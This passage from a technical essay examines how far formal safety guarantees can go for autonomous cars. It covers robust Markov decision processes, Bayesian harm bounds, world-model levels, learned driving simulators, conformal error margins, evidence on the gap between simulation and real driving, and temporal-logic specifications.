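| What the model assumes about p | Risk at speed | Risk when slow |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.00012 |
| Exactly 0.01 | 0.0149 | 0.0012 |
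| Between 0.001 and 0.01 | 0.0015 to 0.0149 | 0.00012 to 0.0012 |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.02 |

Suppose the specification allows a risk of at most 0.002. A modeller who uses the favourable estimate of 0.001 approves the fast policy. A verifier that considers the whole range rejects it, because the risk could be as high as 0.0149. The slow policy passes even in the worst case. The slow car spends twice as long beside the van, so it is almost twice as likely to encounter someone, but it is much less likely to hit them.

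The modeller doesn't need to know p precisely to reach a decision. The slow policy meets the limit for any p up to about 0.017, so the range could be considerably wider. To approve the fast policy, the modeller would need evidence that p is below about 0.0013.

In the last row, the pedestrian model is nondeterministic, so it includes the possibility that someone steps out but assigns no probability to it. Both policies then fail, and the verifier cannot show that one is far safer than the other.

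### Robust Markov decision processes

In *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), Suilen, Badings and colleagues survey models that replace the exact probabilities of a Markov decision process with a set of possible ones. The crossing model is a simple case, an interval Markov decision process, in which each probability has a lower and an upper limit.

Such a model works like a game in which the agent chooses an action, and then an imaginary opponent, called nature, chooses the permitted probabilities that are worst for the agent. Robust value iteration calculates the worst-case risk by working backwards from the last step. With one step left at speed, the risk is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. With two steps left, someone steps out in the first with probability 0.01, and otherwise the car faces the one-step risk, so the total is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.00995. With three steps left, the same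 calculation gives 0.01485, as in the table. If the car can change speed on the way, the procedure also picks the action with the lowest worst-case risk at each step.

Finding the worst probabilities takes slightly more work when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose that in each step someone runs out with probability 0.0005 to 0.002, someone walks out with probability 0.0005 to 0.008, and nobody appears with probability 0.99 to 0.999. The algorithm first gives every outcome its lower limit. These add up to 0.991, which leaves 0.009 to distribute. It then gives running, the most dangerous outcome, as much of this as the upper limit allows, 0.0015, and gives walking the remaining 0.0075.

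This method assumes that nature can choose the probabilities for each state and action independently, a property called rectangularity. This assumption can make the result too pessimistic. Suppose that on dry days p is 0.01 and the slow car hits someone who steps out with probability 0.02, while on wet days p is only 0.001 but the probability of a hit is 0.2, because the tyres grip less. The risk is about 0.0012 in either weather, so the slow policy meets the 0.002 limit every day. But independent intervals also allow the dry-day p to be combined with the wet-day probability of a hit, although the two never occur on the same day. The worst-case risk is then 0.0117, so the verifier rejects the policy. Keeping track of such connections takes a lot of computation. Suilen and colleagues report that, for a standard type of objective, evaluating a policy takes polynomial time with independent convex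 sets, a class that includes intervals, but is NP-hard in general without independence, which means that no efficient method is known.

The intervals can come from data. If the observations are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives a range that contains the true probability with a chosen level of confidence. Using it to estimate p to within 0.001 with 95% confidence requires about 1.8 million observed steps. Sharper methods need fewer when the event is rare, but any guarantee based on a 95% interval still has a 5% chance of relying on a range that excludes the true probability.

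Some ranges reflect real variation, so more data will not shrink them. Suilen and colleagues give the example of a drone flying in uncertain weather. Historical records show how likely each kind of weather is, so engineers can ask for a policy that is safe in weather conditions with a combined probability of at least 99%, instead of one designed for the worst weather imaginable. PRISM and Storm, two established programs for checking probabilistic models, support basic interval models, but the survey describes general-purpose tools for other robust models as limited.

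The car can also be uncertain about something that stays the same, such as whether it is at a quiet crossing or a busy one. If nature can choose a new p at every step, the car can learn nothing about the next step from past observations. If p is fixed but unknown, every step in which nobody appears makes it more likely that the crossing is a quiet one. Suilen and colleagues describe a model for this case, the multi-environment Markov decision process. It is a finite list of complete models, one of which is true. The best policy may then depend on everything the car has observed.

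### Uncertainty over whole models

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to a system that learns its world model from data. The system considers a list of theories, each a complete probabilistic description of how the data arise. Each theory starts with a prior probability. After observing data D, the system updates this to a posterior probability, proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of D under the theory.

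Bengio and colleagues assume that one of the theories is right, but that no one knows which. Averaging all the theories' estimates of harm could give too little weight to the right one. Using the highest estimate is safe but may block almost everything. They therefore look for the plausible theory that predicts the most harm, and they prove two main bounds.

The first bound applies when the observations are independent and come from the same distribution. For a proposed action, the system finds the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. Once there is enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than this theory's prediction. The result doesn't specify how much data is enough.

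The second bound also covers data whose distribution changes over time. The system ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let δ be the acceptable chance that the bound fails. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest prediction among the theories kept.

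The proof works because the true theory's posterior rarely falls very far. On average, 1 divided by this posterior does not increase over time, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior therefore always stays at or above δ times its prior. Since that lower bound is more than α, and all the posteriors add up to 1, the system keeps the true theory.

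Suppose p, the probability that someone steps out onto the crossing in a given time step, is 0.001 under one theory and 0.01 under another, and each theory has a prior of one half. If the car's sensors observe the crossing for 400 steps and nobody steps out, the posterior probability of the theory with p = 0.01 falls to 2.6%.

- Averaging the theories gives the fast policy a risk of 0.0018, just within the 0.002 limit.
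- The first bound selects the quiet theory and gives 0.0015, so it also approves the policy.
- With δ = 0.05, the second bound requires α to be below 0.025. With α = 0.02, it keeps the busy theory, gives a risk of 0.0149 and rejects the policy.

A busy crossing produces 400 quiet steps in a row about 1.8% of the time. When that happens, only the last rule prevents the car from driving too fast. After 31 more quiet steps, the busy theory drops out and this rule permits the fast policy as well. This happens at a busy crossing about 1.3% of the time, well within the 5% that δ allows.

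Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds in a game with 10 possible actions, each described by 10 features that were either 0 or 1. A hidden list, one of 1,024 possible lists of 10 zeros and ones, determined the average reward for each action. The agent favoured actions with high expected rewards, but a reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the game. A guardrail blocked any action whose estimated chance of an explosion was too high. The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 steps for each setting.

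When α was close to 0, the guardrail based on the second bound blocked almost everything, so explosions were few but reward was low. When α was close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as averaging the theories. The guarantee applies only when α is very close to 0. Each list had a prior of 1/1,024, so a 5% failure chance requires α to be below about 0.00005. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the second bound to averaging, except when a proven limit is worth a large loss of performance.

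The most demanding assumption is that the true theory is on the list and has a prior above zero. This may be reasonable in a game with 1,024 possibilities, but no list is likely to contain an exactly correct theory of a city street. If every theory leaves out the same hazard, the bound offers no protection against it. The system must also calculate the posteriors accurately, which is usually impractical for rich models. Bengio and colleagues list both problems as open, along with how to limit excessive caution.

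*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) addresses some of these problems by giving a cautious agent trusted mentors, which limits how much performance it loses through caution. The agent's real rewards are always between 0 and 1, but it considers a very large loss possible. Once it has been receiving high rewards, unfamiliar situations therefore risk a large loss for little possible gain. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls too low, and also at random times that become less frequent. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor. They also prove that its own reward-seeking never causes a new kind of event before a mentor does, provided the event has a simple enough description. Their proof still assumes that the true environment is among the agent's models.

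*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that makes predictions using many theories, weighted by how well they fit the data and how simple they are. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops a safety argument for the Scientist AI's predictor. A guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the estimated odds of harm too much. The paper bounds the probability that training produces a predictor that is dangerous despite this guardrail. The bound is the product of two quantities: the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar errors, and the factor by which training could increase that share. The paper argues that both are small but does not measure them.

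This guarantee also defines harm by the ideal Bayesian posterior instead of the real world, so it doesn't establish whether the data reveal the relevant hazards. It also assumes that withholding a prediction is the cautious choice. In a moving car, doing nothing means continuing at the same speed, so the car needs a fallback action such as braking, and engineers have to assess the risk of that action separately.

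## Building a world model and testing it against the road

Most of these guarantees assume that the real road is among the possibilities in the model. How far engineers can trust that assumption depends on where the model came from and how well it has matched real driving.

### Where a world model comes from

| Source of the model | Who can inspect it | How it fails outside its data |
|---|---|---|
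| Engineers write equations and rules | Anyone who can read them | The equations keep giving answers where they no longer hold |
| A program fits a model to measurements | Experts can test its predictions, but can read its contents only if it is small | It extrapolates, often without any sign of lower confidence |
| A language model writes code and people audit it | Programmers and traffic experts, line by line | Behaviour that neither the language model nor the auditors thought of is missing |
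| A neural network learns to generate scenes (a learned simulator) | People can watch the scenes but cannot read the rules behind them | It generates plausible scenes that could not happen |

*A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins* (Zhang, Badakis and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical hand-written model of a one-tenth-scale car. In a time step of length Δ, a car with speed v moves vΔ metres in the direction it is facing, and its heading changes by (vΔ/l) tan δ, where l is the distance between the axles and δ is the steering angle. The equations leave out tyres, inertia and friction, so the modelled car turns in a circle of radius l/tan δ at any speed.

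For a full-size car with a wheelbase l of 2.7 metres and a steering angle of 10 degrees, the turning radius is 15.3 metres. At 20 metres per second, staying on that circle takes a sideways acceleration of 26 metres per second squared, more than twice what ordinary tyres can provide. A real car would slide off the road where the modelled one follows the curve. An engineer can find this fault by reading the equations alone.

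Measurements can capture effects that nobody wrote down, but only for the conditions in which they were taken. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) sent the same steering commands to a small physical car and its simulated twin. The simulated car's turning radius was too small by 0.16 metres in right turns and by 0.81 metres in left turns, where the real radius was 1.79 metres. The researchers suspect that the twin's makers had calibrated it on right turns.

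People can still read the code when a language model writes it. In the Scenic program for the pedestrian crossing, an auditor can see that walking speeds range from 0.9 to 2.1 metres per second and object that children run faster. Omissions are harder to notice, such as a missing line for a second pedestrian who follows the first. Dalrymple and colleagues expect accurate prediction to be the main difficulty with this method.

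They also rank world models on a scale by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

- **Level 0:** There is no world model, and assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design.
- **Level 1:** The world model is a trained black-box simulator.
- **Level 2:** A machine-learned system generates causal models. People can test it by checking that it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature.
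- **Level 3:** The world model consists of one or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited. Machine learning may have helped to write them.
- **Level 4:** The world model comes with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics.
- **Level 5:** There is no world model, because the proof covers every possible world.

Level 5 is very restrictive because a specification must hold in every possible world. A limit on the acceleration commanded by the software can, but "no collision" cannot, since the brakes fail in some worlds. Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-written models at Level 4 or 5, which seems generous. The steering equations above contradict physics at high speed, so even a careful audit would put them no higher than Level 3, and only for slow driving. One system can combine several levels, for example by using a stronger model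 for its sensors than for the people around it.

### Learned simulators for driving

The driving simulators that attracted the most attention in 2025 and 2026 are at Level 1. Waymo (2026) built its Waymo World Model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. The simulator outputs camera images and matching data for lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Engineers control it with driving commands, a layout of the road and traffic, or text. Because Genie 3 learned from a huge variety of videos, the simulator can produce scenes that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Waymo's announcement uses videos to illustrate the simulator's realism but includes no measurements of it.

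The British company Wayve has a series of simulators called GAIA. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes the second, which generates video for several cameras at once from inputs that include the ego car's speed, the weather, the road layout and the positions of other road users. According to EVMagz, GAIA-3 followed in late 2025 with 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as GAIA-2, and roughly ten times the training data. Wayve says that tests in GAIA-3 closely mirror real driving results and that the rejection rate for synthetic tests has fallen fivefold, Autonomous Vehicle International reports. The fivefold fall alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because the rate could have dropped from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%.

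NVIDIA has published more detailed measurements for its simulator, OmniDreams, which it trained on 21,000 hours of driving scenes. At each step, OmniDreams receives a text prompt, the recent camera frames and a simple map with lanes and boxes for other road users, and generates the next few frames. The driving policy uses these frames to choose an action, and a separate program, AlpaSim, updates the positions of the cars.

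The technical report *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) measures realism in three ways. Fréchet video distance compares the statistical features of generated and real videos, and a lower value means they are more alike. In 20-second runs, the distance rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five, so the scenes became less realistic. The developers also ran standard detection software on the generated frames to check that vehicles and lane lines appeared in the positions given by the map.

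Finally, they tested four driving policies in 501 scenes, both in OmniDreams and in NuRec, a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. Both simulators ranked the policies in the same order by their rate of collisions and road departures. The report calls this direct evidence that OmniDreams can stand in for the real world when comparing policies, but the evidence looks weaker than that. Three of the four policies were the same model with four, two and one cameras, so one would expect them to rank in that order. NuRec is itself a simulator, and the comparison counted incidents only while the car was within 4 metres of its recorded path. Two simulators can also give the same ranking but different crash rates, and a safety specification usually depends on the crash rate.

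A learned simulator is a mathematical function, so in principle one could prove things about it. But "no collision" is a statement about positions, and the simulator outputs pixels. In the NVIDIA system, AlpaSim tracks the positions, so a proof about collisions would mostly concern AlpaSim's rules for traffic and physics. But OmniDreams determines what the policy sees, so to cover every case, the verifier would also need a description of all the images OmniDreams could generate for a given scene. There is no practical way to obtain one for a network of this size.

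Sampling gives a weaker result. If three million independent runs contain no collision, the chance of a collision in the simulator is below one in a million per run, with 95% confidence. This bound applies to the road only if the simulator is accurate in the rare cases that could cause a collision.

Another problem Zou identifies is that these models learn correlations. A simulator may learn that collisions are more common when visibility is poor, but engineers need a causal model to find out how a drop in visibility alone affects a car's safety.

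### Sound abstraction

A sound abstraction is a simpler model that still allows every relevant behaviour that can really occur. This condition also lets a proof about the simpler model carry over to a more detailed one.

To state this in symbols, let α(x) be the model's description of a real state x. Let F(x, u) be the set of real states that can follow x after the action u, and let G(s, u) be the set of states that can follow s in the model. The model is sound if, for every real state x and every action u:

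**if x′ ∈ F(x, u), then α(x′) ∈ G(α(x), u)**

This condition means that the model allows the description of anything that can really happen next. If the model's starting states also include the description of every real starting state, applying the condition one step at a time covers a whole trajectory. The descriptions must also preserve violations, so that a real collision is never described as safe. If all this holds, a proof that no collision can happen in the model also proves that none can happen on the road.

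Suppose the model describes the lead car only by its position and speed, and allows accelerations from −6 to 3 metres per second squared. If the lead car is moving at 20 metres per second, the model predicts a speed between 14 and 23 after one second. A real car that brakes at 9 metres per second squared slows to 11, which is outside that range, so the model is unsound. Allowing braking of up to 10 would cover this case, but the ego car would then have to stay further behind the lead car.

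Soundness is different from accuracy. A model in which the lead car always holds its speed usually predicts well, but it is unsound because lead cars sometimes brake. A model in which the lead car may do anything its tyres permit is sound in this respect but predicts very little.

Dalrymple and colleagues use a more general definition, f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g, which also allows probabilities and several descriptions of one state. Here f is the real dynamics, a relates real states to model states, and g is the model's dynamics. The operations are read from left to right. Whatever one gets by taking a real step and then describing the result must be included in what one gets by describing the state first and then taking a step in the model.

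Proving this from the laws of physics, as Level 4 requires, would take an immense amount of computation. The proof would also need initial conditions that those laws don't provide, such as whether a child is standing behind the van.

### Error bounds for learned models

A learned model that predicts a single next state is almost never sound, because the real next state nearly always differs slightly from the prediction. Adding an error margin turns the prediction into a set of states, which may be large enough to include the real one. Several research groups now use conformal prediction to choose this margin.

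The method uses n recorded transitions held out from training. Engineers calculate the model's error on each, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and use the one at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the margin. With 999 transitions and δ = 1%, this is the 990th smallest error. The error on the next transition then stays within the margin with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee requires the old and new transitions to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability.

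*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to robots that work from camera images. Its model compresses the images into a shorter list of learned features and predicts how these change after each action. For a plan of T steps, the method allows a failure probability of δ/T at each step, so the total is at most δ. It then calculates a reachable tube, which contains all the states that could occur at each step given the error margins. The planner looks for a plan whose whole tube stays inside a safe region marked out by a second learned model, which is calibrated in the same way. The researchers tested the system on navigation, picking up objects and handling flexible materials.

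This makes it possible to prove things about a learned model, but the amount of data needed grows quickly. A finite margin requires at least T/δ − 1 calibration transitions. For a 5% failure probability over 20 steps, 399 are enough. Holding the chance of exceeding the margin in an hour of driving (36,000 steps) to Mobileye's target of 10⁻⁹ would require 3.6 × 10¹³ transitions, or a billion hours of recordings, which is as long as the test drive the world model was supposed to replace. The comparison is somewhat unfair because few prediction errors lead to a death, but the method cannot distinguish those few from the rest.

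*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its model predicts the state after one step, two steps and so on directly from the starting state, and each prediction has its own error bound. Software for verifying neural networks then checks the safety condition. Adding up the failure probabilities of all the steps gives a bound for the whole trajectory, even if the errors are related.

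Exchangeability is the weak point of all these methods. Mittal and Gupta (2026) demonstrate this in *Calibrated for Which Policy?* with a published model of a robot arm. They calibrated its error margins to cover 90% of outcomes, using data where small movements were common. On data where large movements were common, the same margins covered only 55%. Only the mix of actions had changed. Margins calibrated on a cautious driving policy could likewise fail for a sporty one.

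Mittal and Gupta restored coverage to 91% by giving more weight to the calibration examples that resembled the new mix. With this weighting, 500 calibration examples provided only as much information as about 73. The correction works only if the old data include the actions that the new policy takes, and if the surroundings respond to each action as before. Pedestrians, for example, may respond differently once they learn that a car always yields.

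Engineers have better options for physical systems with known equations. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) compares learned world models with the older practice of simplifying physical equations, which often provides bounds calculated from those equations. It notes that conformal guarantees are weakest under new conditions, where critical systems need them most. This suggests using equation-based bounds for the car's own motion and keeping conformal margins for inputs such as camera images, which have no simple equations.

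Other work connects learned models to sound abstraction more directly. A barrier function is a mathematical certificate that a system cannot leave a safe region. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot policies, describes when a barrier function for a model's learned features also holds for the real robot, mainly requiring that the learned dynamics approximately match the real dynamics. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), a position paper, proposes that an agent should learn a predictive model and build a symbolic abstraction for the verifier at the same time. Both approaches still require someone to check how closely the model matches the world.

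### Looking for behaviour outside the model

Engineers cannot prove that a model of drivers and pedestrians is sound, because no equation determines what these people can do. They can look for counterexamples through conformance testing, in which they translate each moment of a recorded drive into the model's terms and check whether the model allows what happened next.

If a model assumes that a lead car never brakes harder than 6 metres per second squared, one recording of a lead car braking at 9 refutes it, unless the sensor was wrong. The engineers can then raise the limit, or exclude the conditions in which the braking happened from the operational design domain. A long record without a counterexample shows only that violations are rare in similar conditions. The test can also miss a whole category of behaviour if the recording uses the same categories as the model. For example, engineers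 can't discover from a log that lists only cars that their model omits pedestrians. This type of gap has played a part in real crashes.

Because a simulator produces only one run at a time, engineers measure how far a real trajectory deviates from the simulated one. The Skorokhod metric, for example, gives the largest deviation in position or timing. If engineers can bound this deviation for all runs, the real car will also meet any rule that the simulated car meets with a large enough margin.

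### From simulation to the track

Fremont and colleagues measured such deviations in 2020, in tests with a hesitating pedestrian. They built a digital copy of a Californian test track and simulated 1,294 versions of a scene in which a car turns right and a pedestrian crosses in front of it. The specification required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart, and about 2% of the simulated runs violated it.

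From these, the researchers chose two unsafe cases, three that were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two clearly safe ones. They repeated all seven on the real track with a full-size car and a pedestrian dummy on a motorized platform.

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Same result on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe | 15 | 14 (93.3%) |

The car hit the dummy in one of the unsafe cases, after its software had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The one violation in a supposedly safe case was a near miss, with a smallest distance of 1.94 metres, compared with 5.85 metres in the simulation.

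These results support using simulation to choose track tests, since choosing them at random would have found few failures. They are much weaker evidence that a test passed in simulation will also be passed on the track. With one violation in 15 runs, the true violation rate could be as high as 32% at the 95% confidence level. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but they were repetitions of only five cases.

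The Skorokhod distances were too large to transfer a guarantee from simulation to the track. In the four track runs with good position data, the average distance between the real trajectory and its simulations was between 5 and 11, in units that combine metres and seconds. Even the safest of the seven simulated cases met the 2.5-metre rule with only 3.45 metres to spare. Repeated simulations of the same run were 1.1 to 3.7 apart on average because of variation in the driving software.

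Lambertenghi and colleagues ran a newer comparison with their small car on indoor tracks with obstacles. They tested an end-to-end system, in which one neural network turns camera images into driving commands, and a modular system, which detects obstacles with lidar and then plans a path. In a mixed-reality version of the tests, they added simulated objects to a real car's sensor data as it drove.

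| System and course | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality | Failures in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, harder course | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, harder course | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

On the easier course, and for the modular system in the unfamiliar room, nothing failed in simulation or in reality. For the end-to-end system on the harder course, the simulation predicted failures that did not happen. In the other two cases, it missed real failures.

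The researchers then gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles on the harder course. It completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, so the earlier failures came from perception. The experiment had few runs and used a model car indoors, which is very different from driving on a street, but the result fits what engineers said in interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies. They said that a simulator can be good enough for testing planning or control and still be unsuitable for testing perception.

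Evidence of this kind is still patchy. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving. About three-quarters of the studies proposed ways to reduce it. Only 61 used more than one type of measure, such as sensor accuracy together with driving behaviour. These 61 did not establish which differences change a test's result, and a more realistic image, for example, may not affect whether the car stops.

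### What a model error costs

The bound from Dalrymple and colleagues, under which a guarantee survives n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, does not require the model's errors to be independent. It requires only that the probability of the model failing to cover the next real step, given that it has covered every step so far, is at most ε. Each step then multiplies the chance that the model has covered everything by at least 1 − ε. A policy that never violates the specification in the model can violate it in reality only once the model has failed to cover a step.

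At ten steps a second, with ε = 10⁻⁶, the guarantee holds for an hour with probability at least 0.999999³⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 96.5%.

| Driving time | Lost if ε = 10⁻⁶ | Lost if ε = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.01% | 0.00001% |
| 1 hour | 3.5% | 0.0036% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 0.029% |
| 1,000 hours | Almost everything | 3.5% |

The same model can therefore support a useful guarantee for one pedestrian crossing but not for a year of driving. The effect of a given ε over time also depends on the length of the step. If the model took a hundred steps a second and ε were still 10⁻⁶, the loss over an hour would be 30%.

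If conformance testing finds no violation in N independent steps, then ε is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Showing that ε is below 10⁻⁶ would therefore take three million independent steps. At a tenth of a second per step, 83 hours of recordings contain that many steps, but steps so close together are far from independent. If all 83 hours were recorded on dry roads, for example, they would provide no information about ice.

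Counting is impractical for stricter targets. Guaranteeing at most one failure in 10⁹ hours requires an ε of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴, and confirming it requires three billion hours of recordings. Engineers who rely only on counting gain little from building a world model beyond being able to reuse some of the data. Recordings of human drivers can show how hard lead cars brake, which remains valid evidence when the ego car's software changes, but the change may invalidate evidence about how people react to the ego car.

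Tyre grip limits how hard an ordinary car can brake, so a model that allows for this limit may have a far lower error rate than anyone could demonstrate by counting errors in recordings. The car's manufacturer can measure its brakes and sensors on a test bench, and a fleet operator can use runtime monitors to count how often an assumption fails in service. No comparable limit on pedestrians' movement still lets the car move at a useful speed, so nobody is in a good position to know the part of ε that comes from pedestrians.

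Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A critic can look up and dispute an assumption such as a braking limit, but ε is less explicit because it stands for everything the modeller left out.

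## Writing acceptable behaviour as a formal specification

Even a perfectly accurate world model only describes what can happen. Engineers still have to state which trajectories are acceptable, and the kind of mathematical statement they choose limits what they can require. The simplest specifications, which logicians call properties, apply to one trajectory at a time. For example, one complete run of a car is enough to determine whether "no collision" holds for that run.

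### Safety and liveness

A safety property is one whose violations always show within a finite time. Once two cars have touched, nothing afterwards can make "no collision" true again. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, such as "the car reaches its destination". No finite recording can show that it has been violated, because a car that has been stuck for an hour might still arrive.

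In the 1980s, the computer scientists Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. For a property P, the safety part accepts every trajectory that never reaches a point where P has become impossible. The liveness part accepts every trajectory that either satisfies P or violates the safety part. Only the trajectories that satisfy P satisfy both parts.

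Splitting a property into its safety and liveness parts can reveal a requirement that nobody intended. For example, the safety part of "the car waits at the line until the crossing is clear" is that the car never passes the line before the crossing has cleared. The liveness part is that the crossing eventually clears, which depends on the pedestrians. If someone stands there forever, the car violates the property even if it keeps waiting at the line.

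A car that never leaves its garage satisfies "no collision", so a useful specification must also require progress (a liveness property). Engineers usually add a deadline, which turns the liveness property into a safety property. "The car arrives within an hour" is a safety property because an hour's recording is enough to show a violation.

AI researchers use the word "safety" more broadly. Dalrymple and colleagues apply it to the most important specifications of correct behaviour, whichever technical class they belong to. In the car industry, the standard ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, a definition Koopman and Widen (2024) discuss in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. Risk depends on how likely harm is, so no single trajectory can show whether a car is safe in this sense.

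### Temporal logic at the crossing

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order and timing. Its best-known version, linear temporal logic, builds formulas from simple facts such as "the crossing is clear", the usual "and", "or" and "not", and a few operators. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, give the operators these meanings:

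| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G a | a is always true | The car never touches a pedestrian |
| F a | a is eventually true | The car gets past the crossing |
| X a | a is true at the next time step | The brakes are on one step from now |
| a U b | a stays true until b becomes true, and b does become true | The car stays behind the line until the crossing is clear |

Signal temporal logic adds time limits and lets formulas compare measured quantities, such as speed, with thresholds. In this language, "if a pedestrian is on the crossing, the car stops within three seconds" becomes:

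**G (ped → F[0,3] (v = 0))**

Here "ped" is true whenever a pedestrian is on the crossing, v is the car's speed, and the arrow means "if … then". F[0,3] means "at some moment in the next three seconds", and G means that the rule applies at every moment of the journey. "Ped" has to refer to the true state of the crossing. If it referred to what the car's camera detects, a car with a broken camera that detected no pedestrians would satisfy the rule.

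The English sentence sounds reasonable, but the formula has several odd consequences:

- The car has to stop for a pedestrian on a crossing it has already passed.
- While the pedestrian is crossing, the car may creep forward as long as it comes to a brief halt every three seconds.
- The car may stop anywhere, including on top of the crossing.
- With a one-second reaction time and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car can stop within three seconds only from 12 metres per second (43 kilometres an hour) or less. Anyone driving at 50 breaks the rule as soon as a pedestrian appears.

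A better rule uses the distance d from the car to the line, which is negative once the car has passed it. With the same reaction time and brakes, and speed in metres per second, the car needs v + v²/12 metres to stop:

**G ((ped ∧ d ≥ v + v²/12) → (d ≥ 0 W ¬ped))**

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". W means "until" but does not require the crossing ever to clear. So if a pedestrian is on the crossing and the car can still stop before the line, the car must stay behind the line until the crossing is clear.

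This version has a different loophole. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 53 metres to stop. If a child steps out from behind the van when the car is 40 metres away, the condition is false and the rule requires nothing. The faster a car approaches, the less often the rule applies to it. A complete specification must also limit the car's speed before anyone appears, much as safe-distance rules limit how closely a car may follow another.

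### Measuring how well a trajectory satisfies a formula

A formula can also have a graded reading, called its robustness, which is the margin by which a trajectory satisfies or violates it. Suppose the speed limit is 50 kilometres an hour and a car's recorded speeds are 46, 49, 51 and 48. The margins are 4, 1, −1 and 2. "Always" takes the smallest margin, so the trajectory scores −1, and the negative sign means the car broke the limit.

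"Eventually" takes the largest margin instead. For the rule "at some point the car drops to 47 or below", the same speeds have margins of 1, −2, −4 and −1, so the score is 1. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. These operations are enough to score any formula.

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that software that plans a car's path needs a graded score for cases where every available path breaks some rule. A true-or-false reading rates all those paths the same, but with a graded score the software can identify the path that breaks the rules least. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) point out in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* that margins also suit laws with vague terms, such as a "sufficient" following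 distance.

The standard score depends only on the worst moment, so a car that drives at 51 for an instant and one that does so for an hour both score −1. Researchers have proposed many alternatives, including averages and measures of how long a violation lasts, and Halder and colleagues add one that combines the size of a violation with its timing. If a rule joins a speed limit and a minimum distance with "and", computing the score also means comparing kilometres an hour with metres. Being 1 kilometre an hour too fast then counts the same as being 1 metre too close to a pedestrian, unless someone rescales the two, which looks like a technical detail but requires a value judgement.

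Formulas may also be harder to read than engineers assume. Halder and colleagues cite user studies that cast doubt on whether people can interpret signal temporal logic. This matters if regulators and the public are supposed to check the rules.

### Limits on probability and expected cost

On a real road, some collision is always possible, so "no collision on any trajectory" may rule out driving altogether. A more practical specification limits how likely a collision is. Probabilistic temporal logic can express this directly:

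**P≤0.0001 [F≤600 collision]**

At ten steps a second, this means the probability of a collision in the next minute is at most 1 in 10,000. The statement is about the whole distribution of trajectories that a policy produces under a world model, so a single run, with or without a collision, doesn't show whether it is true.

Engineers can instead limit the expected harm, which weights each outcome by its severity. Suppose a death counts as 100 times as bad as a minor injury. A policy that causes one minor injury in every 1,000 journeys has the same expected harm as one that causes a death in every 100,000. To treat these policies differently, engineers need a separate limit for each level of severity. Dalrymple and colleagues mention this option, called a societal risk curve, which sets how many events of each magnitude society will tolerate per year.

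Some requirements compare trajectories with one another. For example, a car should brake equally early for two pedestrians who differ only in skin colour. No single trajectory can satisfy or violate this requirement, because it concerns what the car would have done for the other pedestrian. Computer scientists call such requirements hyperproperties, and Dalrymple and colleagues include them among the requirements a safety specification can express.

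### What a reward function cannot express

In reinforcement learning, the designer assigns a numerical reward to each step. The system searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

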